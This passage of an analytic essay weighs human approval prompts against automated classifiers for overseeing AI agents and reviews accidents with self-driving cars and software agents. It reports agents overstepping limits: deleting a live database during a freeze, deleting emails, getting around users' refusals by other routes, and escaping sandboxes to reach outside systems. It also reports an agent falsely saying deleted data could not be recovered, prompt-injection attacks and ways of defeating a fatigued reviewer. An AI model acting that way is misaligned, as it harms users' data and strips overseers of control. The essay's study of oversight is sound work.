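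Some of those misses resulted from a choice to interrupt users less often. The classifier's quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of the real overreach. Adding the slower second stage, which spares users most of the wrongful blocks, raised the miss rate to 17%. So for every 100 dangerous actions of this kind, auto mode lets through about ten more than it would if Anthropic had accepted far more interruptions. Few companies publish figures for this tradeoff, and these give critics something specific to dispute.

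Those 52 actions can't be used to compare people with the classifier, because they include some that employees had already caught and refused.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent took an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that caused harm at least as severe as damage to a live production system, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level.

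This evidence comes from real work, but it has two weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have done different work or had better backups. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto ones. The rates above would then mean 63 harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 under auto mode, which reverses the result. Anthropic could resolve this second problem by publishing the share of sessions it flagged in each mode.

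The outside tests are less useful for comparing classifiers with people, because neither included human reviewers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, first showed Anthropic its successful attacks and then retested auto mode's improved classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. This is good evidence that the fixes generalised. In the prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without added safeguards, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to stop. The same test is better evidence for OpenAI's version of automated review, which cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

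Anthropic ran, commissioned or took part in all of these tests, and published all the results itself. Some of those results are unfavorable to its product, including the 17% figure.

### Is the average user the right comparison?

The testers had less reason to pay attention than a programmer working on a live service, because the code wasn't theirs and a wrong click could not delete anything they cared about.

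*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study with no employer or institutional funding, offers some evidence. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the task and seven went beyond it, such as reading the user's bank transactions or adding $12 of travel insurance. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the rate for Anthropic's testers.

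Those participants had nothing at risk either, so a lack of stakes cannot by itself explain the 13.6%. Other differences look more important. They answered 18 plain-language prompts, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, which gave them a reason to keep looking. The actions were also much milder than a dangerous shell command, and some people may have refused the insurance because they didn't want to pay for it. The experiment therefore shows that the 13.6% rate isn't fixed across people and settings, but it doesn't show that programmers would catch 60% of dangerous commands.

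In a second group in Yan's study, a model handled eight of the actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, and with groups this small the difference from 59.6% could easily be chance. If the model had blocked those ten actions itself, it would have stopped all seven cases of overreach, but also three actions that the task required. Leaving the decision to participants allowed useful work to continue, but it also let through nearly half of the overreach.

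People do not always pay attention, even when the stakes are real. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything."

A related objection is that Anthropic compared its classifier with users who were already worn down by Claude Code's prompts, which had asked them to judge raw commands dozens or hundreds of times a day. If software outperforms people under those conditions, that is a good reason to change the conditions. A classifier is one way to do that, and better prompts could be another. Anthropic tested the classifier against the old prompts and published no test of better ones.

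People and the classifier also fail differently. People miss many dangerous commands, but they don't all miss the same ones, whereas a command that gets past the classifier may do so for every customer in auto mode, with no warning to anyone. The testers refused about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed. If 50 people each had a 5% chance of refusing such a command, independently of one another, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of them refused it. That would help the other 49 only if the person realised what they had stopped and reported it. However, a company can correct a classifier for everyone at once, as Anthropic did after Apollo's attacks, which isn't possible with human reviewers. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly somebody notices a new kind of failure, which miss rates don't measure.

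Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure" and advised users to keep reviewing such changes by hand. But in one study, people caught one dangerous command in seven. The advice makes sense if careful review means making a few decisions that a person knows are serious, rather than answering a long series of prompts. In auto mode, though, the user has to know in advance when a serious decision is coming. A team that wants to follow the advice would do better to write a rule that makes Claude Code ask before touching production than to rely on someone watching, because Anthropic applies most written permission rules before the classifier.

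### When more questions make people worse

If attention runs out, adding questions can reduce safety. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out with a simple model. A guard, meaning the software that screens an agent's actions, scores each one for risk and sends those above some threshold to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

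C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before they tire. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every danger in the first 25 requests, but the share they catch falls to 60% by the 45th request and is 20% from the 65th onward.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the dangerous ones are spread evenly among the requests that reach the reviewer. The guard is decent but imperfect, so its 40 riskiest-looking actions include nine of the ten dangers and its top ten include five. The results for a reviewer with a capacity of 25 are:

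| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangers the guard lets through | Dangers the reviewer misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Requiring approval for every action is nearly as bad as requiring it for almost none. Turan found the same pattern in a simulation of 125 coding-agent actions, weighted toward hard cases. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of dangerous actions through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% through.

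An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, such an attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard sent 26% of them, the success rate stayed at zero until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

The result follows from the assumptions, as Turan says. Nobody fitted the curve to real reviewers. The model's reviewer starts out perfect, tires only from the number of requests and never recovers. Anthropic's testers did tire, but they caught only about 17% of dangers at the start. If the reviewer in the example caught 17% of dangers in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, sending 40 actions would let 8.5 of the ten dangers through, and sending all 100 would let through 8.9. Sending more requests is still worse, but only slightly,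 because the reviewer misses most dangers from the start. For reviewers like the testers, cutting the number of requests would not be enough. A fresh reviewer would also have to be able to judge the requests that remain.

Mitchell and colleagues think that overseeing an agent does more lasting damage than fatigue. They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what it is doing, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Someone using an AI agent is trying to get a job done while also supervising the software doing it. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over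 time they lose some of the skill they need to notice mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer", and say the design of current products makes it worse.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the argument that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. Others argue that better explanations would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that explanations can help, but say that reading them takes attention that people are already running short of, and that a fluent explanation can make people trust a bad decision. Another argument is that well-aligned agents will need no overseer, but they respond that nobody has yet demonstrated this.

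The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence about agents. Much of the support comes from self-reports and studies of other tasks, including one that measured brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. Still, the argument points to a problem with the remedy that Turan's model suggests, which is to ask people less often so that they save their attention for the questions that matter. If oversight is a skill that needs practice, someone who sees one prompt a week may give it full attention and still have no idea what the agent has been doing. An automated reviewer that handles everything except the hardest cases would leave people out of practice for the decisions they still had to make.

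Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security who has lectured on the normalization of deviance since at least 2017, uses the idea to argue against human review, while Johann Rehberger used it to warn against skipping review. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Brandwine compares approving an agent's actions to working among hospital alarms. A new nurse responds to every alarm, but after weeks of false ones misses a real emergency. He says people reviewing agents do a good job, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The theory is compatible with both arguments, because staff can gradually start ignoring a check and a company can gradually remove it.

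Amazon's alternative is to hold a person responsible for what an agent does without asking them to approve each step. Every agent has its own identity, and the logs record which employee it acted for. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of privileges, and further limits depend on the task. Being held responsible gives whoever deploys an agent a reason to set it up carefully. But it takes effect only after the damage, and it doesn't restore a deleted database. Brandwine also relies on analogy and experience, without numbers like those Anthropic provides.

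### Fewer and better questions

Most of this evidence is against asking people to approve every command. Asking about fewer things and making each question easier to answer well might still work. Designers have tried three main versions of this approach.

People evidently engage with plans, and approving one plan can replace dozens of separate approvals. Plan approval is good at catching misunderstood requests but weak at catching improvisation, because a plan covers only what the agent expects to do. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent ran into a login error partway through a task and began searching the user's files for other credentials. No plan written at the start would have listed that step.

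*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the contents came from.

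Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting approval requests on 80 unpaid volunteers, each of whom made 12 decisions. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action cut that to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log cut it to 32.5%. The final version gave the same facts as the log but connected them in a sentence, saying, for example, that an attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. With that version, people approved 24.2%.

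Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further drop in missed malicious requests when those facts were connected, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be chance in a study of this size. With the better prompts, the median decision also took 33 seconds instead of 16, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. At $100 an hour, 33 seconds costs about 92 cents. In the earlier worked example, where the average prompt guards against $2.50 of expected loss, people would have to catch at least 37% of dangers for the prompt to be worth their time. The volunteers caught about 76%, but half of the requests they saw were malicious, and someone who sees one malicious request in 20,000 will not stay that suspicious.

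The timing of people's decisions also matters. A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, and could choose to allow, forbid or be asked. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the task. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, the share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve every action, although they saw fewer prompts. Yan cannot say why, but writing the rules may have made them feel that the boundaries were already in place.

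Developers can require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. If a mistake is easy to reverse, the agent can go ahead and a person can check the result later. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action is reversible and how to reverse it, because practitioners already consider this when judging requests. Zhong and colleagues make more actions reversible. Their file system holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, and lets the agent inspect and undo the effects of its own commands. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and repaired the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the goal, but they stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer interactions with the user, and agents succeeded as often as before.

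This option is the most promising of the three because it reduces both the number of questions and the harm from a wrong answer. But nobody can take back a leaked password, a payment to a fraudster or a sent email. Leaks made up 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied. An agent would still need some other check before anything leaves the user's machine. People could also start approving the changes in the final review without reading them, especially if it presents several hundred changed files at once.

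All three designs depend on the agent respecting a refusal. One of Salerno's interviewees turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. Brandwine has seen agents that lacked permission to delete a database look for another way to delete it, and he reports much better results from explaining why the action is forbidden. If users have only one way to say no, the agent may misread what they are refusing, so an approval prompt could have separate buttons for "not this command" and "don't attempt this at all".

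### What evidence would separate the positions

Anthropic holds that ordinary users review so badly that a classifier is safer. Mitchell and colleagues would answer that users review badly because of what they are shown. An experiment could test both claims by repeating the tester study with several groups, giving one the old prompts and another a few questions about consequences or irreversible actions. Distinguishing a 13.6% catch rate from a 25% one takes about 184 people per group, so Anthropic's 1,053 testers would have been enough for five groups. If people still caught only a small share of dangers when the questions were few and clear, the case for keeping approvals would be weak. If they caught most of the dangers, especially those the classifier missed, Anthropic would have removed a safeguard it could have repaired.

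Dangerous requests would need to be rare in such a test. The high catch rates in the studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues come from short sessions in which a third to a half of the requests should have been refused. After a month of harmless requests, people might do nearly as badly as Anthropic's testers, even if the requests were well written. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing this at work by planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the reviewer notices, which is close to what Anthropic did to its testers. An organisation that did this regularly would know how well its own staff review, and could use the results to decide whether to keep the prompts. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the scores to judge employees.

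Comparisons in real use would need random assignment. A company could give half of its new accounts the old default for a month and count serious harm across all sessions, including those that no safety system flagged. Serious harm is rare, so the test would take millions of sessions, but the largest vendors have that many. The test would also need to track users who stay in manual mode and read everything. They are the most likely to lose from the change, and no published figure shows how many dangerous commands they catch.

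## What do accidents show, and are limits restored afterwards?

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking and cut its crew from two people to one. The best-known accidents with software agents had other causes, such as an instruction that the agent lost or a safeguard that nobody had built.

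Most accidents provide little evidence about developer incentives. An accident directly supports the claim that incentives erode limits only if the developer loosened an existing limit for speed, cost or convenience, and could have prevented the harm by keeping it. If the developer can restore the limit within months of the accident, the limit was probably practical all along.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

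The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data, video of the operator and details of how Uber ran its tests. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes three decisions that left the car with fewer protections.

Uber decided that in an emergency its software would hold off braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for a way around it. The operator could take over during that second but received no alert. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would take harder or more abrupt braking than a set level. If the danger remained after the delay, the software braked only if it could still avoid a collision within its braking limits. If it could not, it sounded an alarm and slowed the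 car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

Uber told investigators it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that wasn't there. Just Auto, reporting on the preliminary findings in 2018, said Uber's reason was to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behaviour". Such behaviour is both uncomfortable and dangerous, since a car that stops suddenly for no reason may be hit from behind. The delay was therefore partly a safety decision, though it depended on an operator watching the road.

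The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk, and Uber had not programmed the software to account for that. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then waited one second, as designed. The car hit her at about 39 mph.

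A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had begun to brake as soon as the software recognised the emergency, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because Uber also capped how quickly the braking force could build up. With the higher cap that Uber adopted after the crash, braking at that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph. Removing the delay would probably not have prevented the collision, but it would have given her a better chance of surviving.

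The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber's software turned that system off whenever the car was driving itself. Uber and Volvo both gave technical reasons for this. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Neither reason is commercial, although Uber could have solved both problems before it tested on public roads.

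The commercial motive is clearest in Uber's staffing decision. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator watched the road while a second sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more test vehicles, and that a new tablet had made the note-taking simple enough for the driver. The NTSB concluded that the change had removed a second pair of eyes and increased the demands on the remaining operator, who sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

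That operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash. A colleague in the next seat might have seen the pedestrian or told the operator to put the phone away.

Uber had already banned its operators from using phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed video of some operators and found 18 who had broken the ban. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. But supervisors rarely checked the video unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB cited research showing that people monitor an automated system less well when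 it seldom fails. Approval fatigue creates the same problem for people supervising agents.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their inattention as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Its evidence supports the conclusion that Uber removed a person from the car to expand its testing while the car's other defences were already weak. This fits Jens Rasmussen's account of layered protection, in which the danger of one change depends on changes that other people have already made. However, the NTSB did not find that commercial pressure caused the crash.

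Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later with all three protections back. It changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and worked with Volvo to decide which system should control the brakes. It shortened the one-second delay in stages before removing it, and reported no increase in false alarms. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that detects when the driver looks away for several seconds, then sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor.

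The speed of these repairs suggests the earlier obstacles were smaller than they had seemed. But Uber had also made its tests much easier by limiting the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, compared with up to 45 mph in Tempe. False alarms are less dangerous at low speed.

### Tesla's warnings to inattentive drivers

A federal regulator pushed Tesla to tighten a limit, and Tesla later relaxed a similar one. Tesla's driver-assistance software requires a person to watch the road, so the car monitors whether the driver is paying attention. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concluded that these checks could be too weak to prevent misuse of the Autosteer feature. A software update added more prominent warnings and stricter checks.

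NHTSA opened a second inquiry in April 2024 because drivers of updated cars had still crashed. It noted that part of the recall remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. Drivers could therefore avoid some of the limits the recall was meant to place on them.

In 2025 Tesla relaxed driver monitoring in Full Self-Driving (FSD), its more advanced package. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update* reported that version 13.2.9 was more tolerant of brief glances away from the road. Tesla did not mention this in the release notes. Owners had complained that the old monitoring was too strict. One found the new version "significantly less annoying", and Tesla's vice president for Autopilot software called the change "much needed".

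Tesla went further that winter. In November 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that the company would let drivers text within a month or two, after looking at the safety statistics. About a month later, Electrek reported, someone asked Musk whether FSD version 14.2.1 allowed texting, and he answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." FSD still required constant supervision. Fortune (2025) pointed out that texting while driving was illegal in every state except Montana, and that Tesla's own Model Y manual told drivers not to use a phone with Autopilot on.

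The statistics meant to justify the change are also disputed. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) released a letter citing a Reuters investigation that found the analysis behind Tesla's claims about FSD's safety weak and misleading. Musk may have relied on other data when he approved texting, but outsiders cannot tell whether the change was a deliberate relaxation backed by evidence unless Tesla publishes that data.

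In a separate letter, NHTSA asked Tesla how a feature that appeared to recommend FSD to drowsy drivers was consistent with its position that drivers must always remain attentive. The regulator was concerned that the feature would encourage people to rely on the software when they were least able to supervise it.

Tesla could argue that strict monitoring also creates risks, because drivers who find the warnings unbearable may look for ways to defeat them, or turn the software off and drive while distracted anyway. If that is common, milder warnings could make the roads safer, much as people might read permission prompts if they saw fewer of them. The argument is weaker for texting, which takes a driver's eyes off the road for longer than a glance at a mirror.

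Tesla's case is therefore better evidence of a convenience motive than Uber's, but it does not link the looser monitoring to a particular crash. Nor did Tesla simply reverse the recall, which concerned Autosteer, while the later changes concerned FSD. A monitor can also be weak without having been loosened. After investigating crashes that involved Ford's partial automation, the NTSB (2026) identified limitations in driver monitoring, deficiencies in how Ford had implemented its system, and insufficient federal oversight. If a monitor was inadequate from the start, the developer failed to build a limit, and explaining that failure requires different evidence.

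### Waymo's assertive cars and the school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis were known for years for excessive caution, but in late 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had made them more assertive. Timid cars had held up traffic, and a Waymo product director said the change was necessary to expand in busy cities. This reason is openly commercial, but more assertive driving isn't necessarily more dangerous, because other drivers can find a hesitant car hard to predict.

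Around the same time, Waymo cars were illegally passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases in the first months of the school year, including five after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles that December. The district reported more violations after the recall, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation.

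The school-bus cases are evidence that a limit failed and that the first repair did not work, but they don't establish that the pursuit of assertiveness caused the violations. A car that waits less might also pass more buses. But the recall treated the problem as a software fault, and Waymo never announced that its cars were allowed to pass a stopped bus. A program can also misread a bus's flashing lights even if it generally drives cautiously. To show that the pursuit of assertiveness was the cause, investigators would need to compare how the software handled the same encounters with buses before and after that change.

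### A database, a cloud service and an inbox

The publicised accidents with software agents are much less well documented. In most cases, outsiders have only a user's account, a company's response and sometimes screenshots of the agent explaining itself. The agent's explanation is poor evidence because it can be plausible but have little to do with what caused the action.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts and runs its customers' programs. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives anyway. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't recover the data.

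The freeze existed only as an instruction to the model. Replit had not separated the development database from the live one, so nothing stopped the agent once it disregarded the instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began to separate the two databases automatically. It also worked on a mode that let people plan changes with the agent without letting it touch their code. Separate databases would very likely have prevented this loss. Replit may not have built them in earlier because it wanted to keep the product simple, but that is a guess. In any case, Replit had not removed an existing protection.

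The accident at Amazon is harder to classify because the company disputes what happened. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, had let its coding agent, Kiro, work on a problem in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, which interrupted a customer-facing service for 13 hours.

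Amazon called this user error, blaming misconfigured access controls, and argued that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same interruption. It added that the event affected only a service for tracking cloud costs in one region, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Afterwards, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers depend on.

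Both accounts can be true. Overly broad permissions made the deletion possible, and an agent that judged badly may have carried it out. Either way, Amazon deployed the agent and controlled the limit that failed, and the new peer review suggests that it thought one person could do too much alone. The *Financial Times* also reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. That target creates pressure to adopt agents quickly, but it isn't evidence that anyone relaxed the access controls to meet it.

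Later that February Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described how an agent had deleted much of her email. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer. She had asked it to suggest which emails to delete or archive, and to wait for her approval before doing anything. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed its record of the conversation. The instruction to wait was lost, and the agent started deleting emails. Yue told it to stop from her phone, but this had no effect, and she had to run to her computer to shut it down.

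Limits that users type into Claude Code have the same weakness. A permission rule outside the conversation would have survived when the agent condensed its record, and it could have blocked the mail program from deleting anything without a click from Yue. She called her error a rookie mistake, but weeks of successful tests had given her a reason to trust the arrangement. Those tests were misleading because they never made the agent condense its record.

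### Which of these accidents support the incentive argument

| Case | What happened to the limit | Documented reason | Would the limit have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber: second operator | The developer removed it | More test cars; a simpler tablet | Possibly |
| Uber: Volvo's emergency braking | The developer switched it off | Radar interference; conflicting brake commands | Very probably |
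| Uber: immediate hard braking | The developer suppressed it | False alarms | No, but the impact would have been slower |
| Tesla: attention warnings in FSD | The developer loosened them | Complaints about strictness | No particular crash to judge by |
| Waymo: stopping for school buses | The software failed to apply it | None; Waymo treated it as a fault | Yes, but the violations in Austin were dangerous rather than injurious |
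| Replit: separate databases | The developer had not built it | None | Very probably |
| Amazon: access to production | The deploying organisation set it too loosely | Amazon describes a mistake | Probably |
| Yue: approval before deleting | The agent lost the instruction | None | Yes, if software had enforced it |

Only the Uber and Tesla rows show a developer weakening a protection. Of these, only Uber's staffing decision combines a commercial reason with a serious accident that the protection might have prevented. The most direct support for the incentive argument therefore comes from a self-driving car accident in 2018. None of the three accidents with software agents fits that description, and the deleted database and inbox mostly illustrate problems other than erosion.

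The other causes can still be connected to incentives. A developer may leave out a safeguard because it would delay the launch, which is a commercial decision even though no limit ever existed. To establish that, investigators would need a record that someone proposed the safeguard and was turned down. When a user switches off a limit, the developer may share the responsibility if the agent's constant questions drove the user to do it, or if the developer made the riskier setting the easiest to find. Many Claude Code users bypass permissions, so many accidents of this kind must be possible, whatever their share of news coverage.

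Cases where an agent disregards an instruction are less relevant to the argument about incentives. Better training or a limit that doesn't depend on the model might fix the problem. The developer's incentives matter here only if it knew that written instructions were unreliable and let people depend on them because an enforced limit would have made the product slower or less convenient. In some cases, agents have also weakened the monitoring of their own work. No developer chose this, and it is a failure of control more than of incentives.

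### OpenAI's pause and the rules that followed

OpenAI restored and tightened limits twice in 2026, even though this hindered its own research somewhat. In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models were running "with reduced safeguards to allow for full testing of cyber risks". OpenAI had loosened this limit on purpose because a test can underestimate dangerous abilities if the model refuses to try, not because customers were impatient. The reduced safeguards left OpenAI more dependent on the isolation, which failed.

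In August OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). It stopped reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, on its latest release candidate for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the July incident and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the company's highest category of hacking ability. On September 9 Lehane (2026) wrote on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company had introduced "stronger isolation for frontier research workloads" and expanded its monitoring.

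Eleven days later, another research model got out by using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). While working on a research question, it contacted an outside chatbot for help. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* recounts, and staff did not halt the model manually until about two and a half hours later.

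The August measures had partly worked. OpenAI learned of the problem quickly, but the isolation and the shutdown both failed. Announcements that a company has strengthened its safeguards therefore warrant caution. Lehane's statement may have been accurate and still have given little indication of whether the safeguards would work.

From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. It decided not to resume training the model that had got out and planned to start a new run instead. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear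 power, though OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". Reuters reported on October 24 that training had resumed with internet access barred.

OpenAI set out the new arrangements on November 18 in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The fullest account of the details comes from a Japanese news site, in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff and public release, and a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The main protection changes as it does:

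- In research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Frontier models train without an internet connection, behind three layers of separation. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through, and if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically.
- Staff then use the model outside that isolation, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. It tests the model's behaviour first and generally requires staff who use Codex to have Auto-review on.
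- After public release, OpenAI adds investigations of suspicious accounts to the checks that act immediately.

The company also built a central control system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a way to stop a particular program. Frontier research jobs also stop if the control system becomes unavailable, whereas Codex can keep running when it fails to fetch an organisation's rules.

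The 35 seconds start only when a person or program gives the order to stop. In September, an order given as soon as a person acknowledged the alert would have stopped the model within about 19 minutes of its first contact with the chatbot, instead of nearly three hours. Nearly all of those 19 minutes would have passed before anyone noticed the problem. An agent can do a good deal of damage in a quarter of an hour, so a faster switch helps most if detection also improves.

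OpenAI repaired its limits with isolation, automated review, monitoring and a better off switch, but it did not go back to asking a person to approve each action. Uber and Amazon, by contrast, put a second person back into the process. OpenAI's choice makes sense for training runs that involve far more actions than people could read, but its repairs depend on software and on people responding to the software's alarms.

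These were also limits on research, where no customer was waiting for an answer. The pause still delayed OpenAI's work, so it is evidence that a company under competitive pressure will sometimes stop. But OpenAI acted after the incidents had become public and the Hugging Face incident had prompted a Senate investigation. It might respond less firmly to a small loss that affects one user and is never reported in the press.

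### Do restored limits last?

The cases give little reason to assume that restored limits last. Tesla's is the most worrying. The company strengthened its attention checks under pressure from a regulator in 2023, and within two years it was relaxing them in a more capable product. The comparison isn't exact, but it shows how a fix can stop applying in practice without anyone revoking it, because the recall covered the old feature and drivers moved on to a new one. OpenAI's supervision requirement for browser agents disappeared in much the same way when the company replaced one product with another.

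Waymo's first repair did not fix the problem, and OpenAI's August measures left a gap that the company hadn't found. In both cases, the public learned of the failure only because something else went wrong. A restored limit needs testing against the original failure and close variations of it. OpenAI's practice of having its own models attack the isolation is one way to find the next gap before it causes a failure.

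Uber's repairs lasted as long as anyone could observe them, but they were never seriously tested. The company was still driving around its one-mile loop when the NTSB finished its report, and it agreed to sell the self-driving division in December 2020. Nobody knows whether Uber would have kept two people in every car once it had hundreds of cars and wanted to carry passengers. OpenAI's rules are too recent to judge, having been in force for only about two months by early December 2026. The pressure to relax them will be greatest when a competitor releases a stronger model or when a long run without incidents makes the precautions look excessive.

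Rasmussen would expect the pressure to return as memories of an accident fade, so repairs that cost little to keep have the best chance of lasting. Uber changed its radar's frequency once and then had Volvo's emergency braking on every trip at almost no further expense. A second operator needs a monthly salary, which a manager looking for savings will notice first. By the same reasoning, Replit's separate databases should outlast a rule requiring someone to approve every change to a live database.

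### What publicised accidents can and cannot prove

A single well-investigated accident can prove that a particular failure is possible. It can also disprove a company's belief that one protection was unnecessary because another would catch the same danger, as it did when Uber relied on its operator. The repair afterwards can show that a limit dismissed as impractical was workable.

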